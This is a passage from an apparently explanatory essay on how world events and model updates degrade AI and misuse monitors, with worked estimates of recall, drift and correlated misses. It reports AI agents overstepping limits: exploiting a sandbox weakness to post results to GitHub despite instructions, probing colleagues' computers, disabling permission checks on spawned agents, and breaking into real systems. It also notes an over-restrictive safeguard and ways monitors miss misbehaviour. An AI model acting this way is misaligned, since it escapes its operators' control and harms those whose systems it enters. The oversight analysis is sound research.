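|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
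| Ordinary | 1,000 | 780 | 220 | 9,990 | 10,770 | 7.2% |
| Attacks triple | 3,000 | 2,340 | 660 | 9,970 | 12,310 | 19.0% |
| Attacks triple and defenders ask more | 3,000 | 2,340 | 660 | 14,470 | 16,810 | 13.9% |

On the last day, the monitor would miss three times as many attacks as on an ordinary day. Staff could easily conclude that it was doing better, because reviewers would have 56% more flags to read and a larger share of those flags would be right.

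An AI company also sees only part of the rise. The British agency said that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. Oathout and colleagues tested models on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyberattacks. The leading open-weight model gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model stayed under 16%. AI companies can't monitor people who run an open model on their own computers. When access is resold, one account may carry the traffic of many unrelated people, which makes grouping flags by customer less informative.

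### What OpenAI's monitors cover

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) focuses mainly on what the company's models do inside the company. It describes a layered system in which probes read the model's internal activity, a language model reviews the model's actions, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond to what remains. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

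Using layers of monitors saves money, but each layer can miss real incidents. If each of four automated layers passed on 95% of the real incidents it received from the layer before, 0.95⁴, or 81%, would reach human reviewers. If an event or a new model cut the first layer's rate to 70%, that figure would fall to 60%, because the later layers couldn't recover the incidents the first one missed. OpenAI hasn't published such rates.

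The company checks the system in several ways, including tests on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. Audits are the most useful for detecting a shock, because tests on recorded incidents show only whether the system still catches what it caught before, and simulated attacks cover only what somebody has thought of.

A monitor must also be running to catch anything. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that might have revealed the problem.

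Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message from that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate testing. The harm may therefore have been small, although the count depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognized harm. No world event caused this failure, and it lasted longer than any shock described so far. Sending a test message with known harmful content through every platform each day would probably have exposed the failure within a day.

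### When the monitored model changes

A new version of a model can change a monitor's inputs as abruptly as a war or a pandemic. OpenAI saw this in 2026 when staff began using a model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a security restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, a messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment it ran in, and published the results on the website GitHub, as the test's own instructions said.

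OpenAI's existing evaluations had not caught this kind of behavior. Many safety controls approve or reject one action at a time, and the model could reach a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

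To test the new monitor, OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be low in severity. This is one of the few comparisons of a company's monitoring before and after a repair, but OpenAI gives no rates, the set of situations was small, and the company had already used such incidents to design the repair. The model also did not always misbehave again when OpenAI repeated a situation.

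Differences between versions are usually smaller. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, but is less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. A monitor tuned on Opus 5 might therefore watch too closely for ignored constraints and not closely enough for acceptance of unverifiable claims.

Releasing new safeguards along with a new model can instead cause too many flags. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" moved a user from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer.

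With self-assessment, an update replaces the monitored model and the monitor at once. The new version may give a priority score of 7 to conversations that the old version would have scored differently. If staff compare this week's flags with last week's, they can't tell whether the users, Claude's behavior or Claude's judgment has changed. Having both versions assess the same old conversations would separate a change in judgment from the other two.

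### Small changes in embeddings

Probes and similar classifiers read a model's internal numbers, which an update to the model can change even when the text is the same. When Sahoo and colleagues simulated such changes, their toxicity classifier's accuracy fell to chance level while its confidence stayed high. This happened at a magnitude of 0.02, which they equate with a rotation of about one degree.

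Whether that is right depends on how they made the change, and they used three methods. One adds random noise to each of the embedding's d numbers. The pieces of noise combine to a length of about 0.02 × √d, almost at right angles to the embedding, which has a length of 1. The angle is therefore

angle = arctan(magnitude × √d)

With 1,024 numbers, √d is 32 and the angle is arctan(0.64), or 33 degrees. A typical number in such an embedding is about 1/32, or 0.03, so noise of 0.02 is two-thirds as large as the number it alters. The other methods add one fixed vector of length 0.02 to every embedding, or rotate all embeddings by 0.02 × 90 degrees.

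| Magnitude | Noise in every number | Same vector added to all | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18° | 0.6° | 0.9° |
| 0.02 | 33° | 1.1° | 1.8° |
| 0.15 | 78° | 8.5° | 13.5° |

The one-degree claim applies only to the fixed vector. For random noise, the paper reports that AUROC fell by less than 5% at magnitudes below 0.01, which means the classifier tolerated a change of up to 18 degrees.

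The paper also reports that all three methods reduced AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest magnitude. This is hard to believe for the fixed vector, because adding the same vector to every embedding moves every score by nearly the same amount, which should leave AUROC almost unchanged.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that training a model to follow instructions makes harmful text harder to separate from harmless text. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-trained model with 4 billion, so the difference in size could explain the result.

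They did not test a real update, and they list the size of the changes in real updates as an open question. Their advice to retrain such classifiers with every new version is still sound, and it is easier to follow than similar advice about world events because a company knows the date of its own update. The labels on its old test texts also remain correct, so it can run the classifier on the new model's embeddings and measure any drop in accuracy before release.

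### Errors that a model shares with its monitor

A separate monitor can make different mistakes from the model it watches, and self-assessment gives up some of that independence. *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that a prompt that has persuaded Claude to help may also persuade it that the conversation was harmless. A small external classifier understands less, but the user has not been persuading it throughout the conversation. O'Shei recommends keeping both.

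The value of a second monitor depends on how strongly its misses are correlated with the first one's. If each misses a share m of harmful conversations and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share that both miss = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

When each monitor's miss rate m is 20% and the misses are independent, both monitors miss the same 4% of the cases they should flag. That share rises to 12% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20% if the correlation is 1, because the second monitor then catches nothing that the first one misses.

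A shock can raise both the monitors' miss rate, m, and the correlation between their misses, ρ. On ordinary days, models make mistakes for many different reasons. When something important happens after all their knowledge cutoffs, they all lack the same fact at the same time. Suppose that m doubles from 20% to 40% and ρ rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The share of cases that two monitors both miss then rises from 7% to 33%, more than quadrupling while each monitor's own miss rate only doubles. These numbers are invented, and O'Shei offers no measurements.

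Self-assessment may avoid the error, because a model that agrees to a harmful request has not necessarily judged it harmless. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* describes frontier models as lacking "metacognitive coherence", meaning that a model may answer a question that it would call harmful if asked. Questioning such a model directly after it replies can reveal a judgment of harm that the reply didn't show. Claude also found cases that other monitors had missed, so its errors are not the same as theirs. Neither point shows how often Claude misjudges conversations in which it has already been persuaded to help.

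### Why shocks could weaken AI oversight

Sudden events may threaten the oversight of AI systems, partly because monitors can share a training cutoff. If one monitor denied a real event, as ChatGPT did with Nicolás Maduro's capture, a second monitor from the same company might not correct it.

The harm is also extremely rare, so a drop in recall is hard to see. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 inside the company caught some kinds of misbehavior in fewer than 0.01% of completions. More serious cases are rarer still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real computer systems during security tests. Staff had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

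Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity, or about one in 120 million transcripts. A monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have raised about 4.8 million false flags on the full set. At one minute per flag, checking them would occupy 40 reviewers for a year.

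Finding all four known incidents is also weak evidence that the search would find unknown ones. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16. And Anthropic designed its search after studying the known incidents.

One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. An earlier scan of 141,000 transcripts had missed it because it didn't include all the tests with internet access. Staff discovered the gap while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator. If a shock made a monitor miss more incidents this rare, months could pass before anyone had an example to learn from.

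A wave of cyberattacks gives a company's security staff urgent work. Some of them may also review what the monitors flag, and they would then have less time to label random samples.

### Why the danger may be smaller

Many of the actions that an agent monitor looks for have little to do with the news, so it can recognize them without information about recent events. For example, OpenAI's long-running model tried to enter computers that belonged to other employees, and it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop. Claude Mythos 5.1 very occasionally started other agents with their permission checks disabled.

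Events can still change what counts as authorized. Suppose attackers begin to exploit a newly discovered flaw, and an engineer tells an agent to install a fix at once and skip the usual review. The instruction is probably genuine, but it might be a good reason for a flag in an ordinary week, and the monitor may have no information about the flaw. A monitor that learns to accept emergencies as an excuse could also fail to flag an agent that cites one that does not exist. Such cases seem limited, and on present evidence shocks are a greater threat to monitors of user misuse, because scams and cyberattacks often exploit the latest news.

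Another reply is that monitors improve along with the models they watch. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues that recognizing misuse is a capability, and the rise in recall from 16% to 96% with model size supports this. With self-assessment, the company gets the improvement automatically because every new Claude is also a new monitor. Greater capability helps a monitor understand an unfamiliar conversation, but it does not supply facts from after the training cutoff. In Kim and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1, a strong model at the time, wrongly flagged three-quarters of the newest genuine papers.

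Search can supply those facts, but it takes more computation than self-assessment. Claude's assessment takes little because it is only a few words written straight after the reply, with no chance to look anything up. A company could limit the extra computation by using search only on conversations that Claude has already flagged, but that would not reveal any harm Claude had missed. Claude would also have to recognize when a search was needed, which the models in Phukan and colleagues' tests often failed to do.

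Users' reactions can make up for some of the missing labels. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) shows that a reasoning model can study how people respond to a model's answers and find failures that nobody had defined in advance. If an event makes a chatbot wrong about something important, many users will object within hours. The method suits mistakes that annoy users. It can miss misuse, because a criminal who got what he wanted will not object. It can also miss failures by an agent that works alone for a day, because there may be nobody to respond.

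### A comparison that nobody has published

No published study seems to have measured how well a monitor of AI systems worked before and after a real event. OpenAI's replay compares monitoring before and after a repair that followed a new model. Anthropic's test with missing categories imitates a new harm, and Leong's drift alarms were tested on artificial changes in the traffic. Whether shocks weaken AI oversight therefore has to be inferred from other monitors, such as newspaper filters and hospital alerts.

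Anthropic may have the data for such a comparison. It had used self-assessment for about three months before cyberattacks began to rise in September. Its staff could take random conversations from August and November, have people label them under the same policy, and run the same version of the monitor on both sets. Using the same version matters because new Claude models came out in the meantime.

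The main obstacle is the number of labels needed. To estimate a recall of about 78% to within 5 percentage points, Anthropic would need around 264 harmful conversations from each month. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, people would have to read 264,000 random conversations to find them. At a minute each, that would take 4,400 hours for each month's sample. A stronger model could save most of this work by selecting the conversations most likely to be harmful, but any harmful conversations that it, like the monitor, failed to recognize would probably stay out of the sample.
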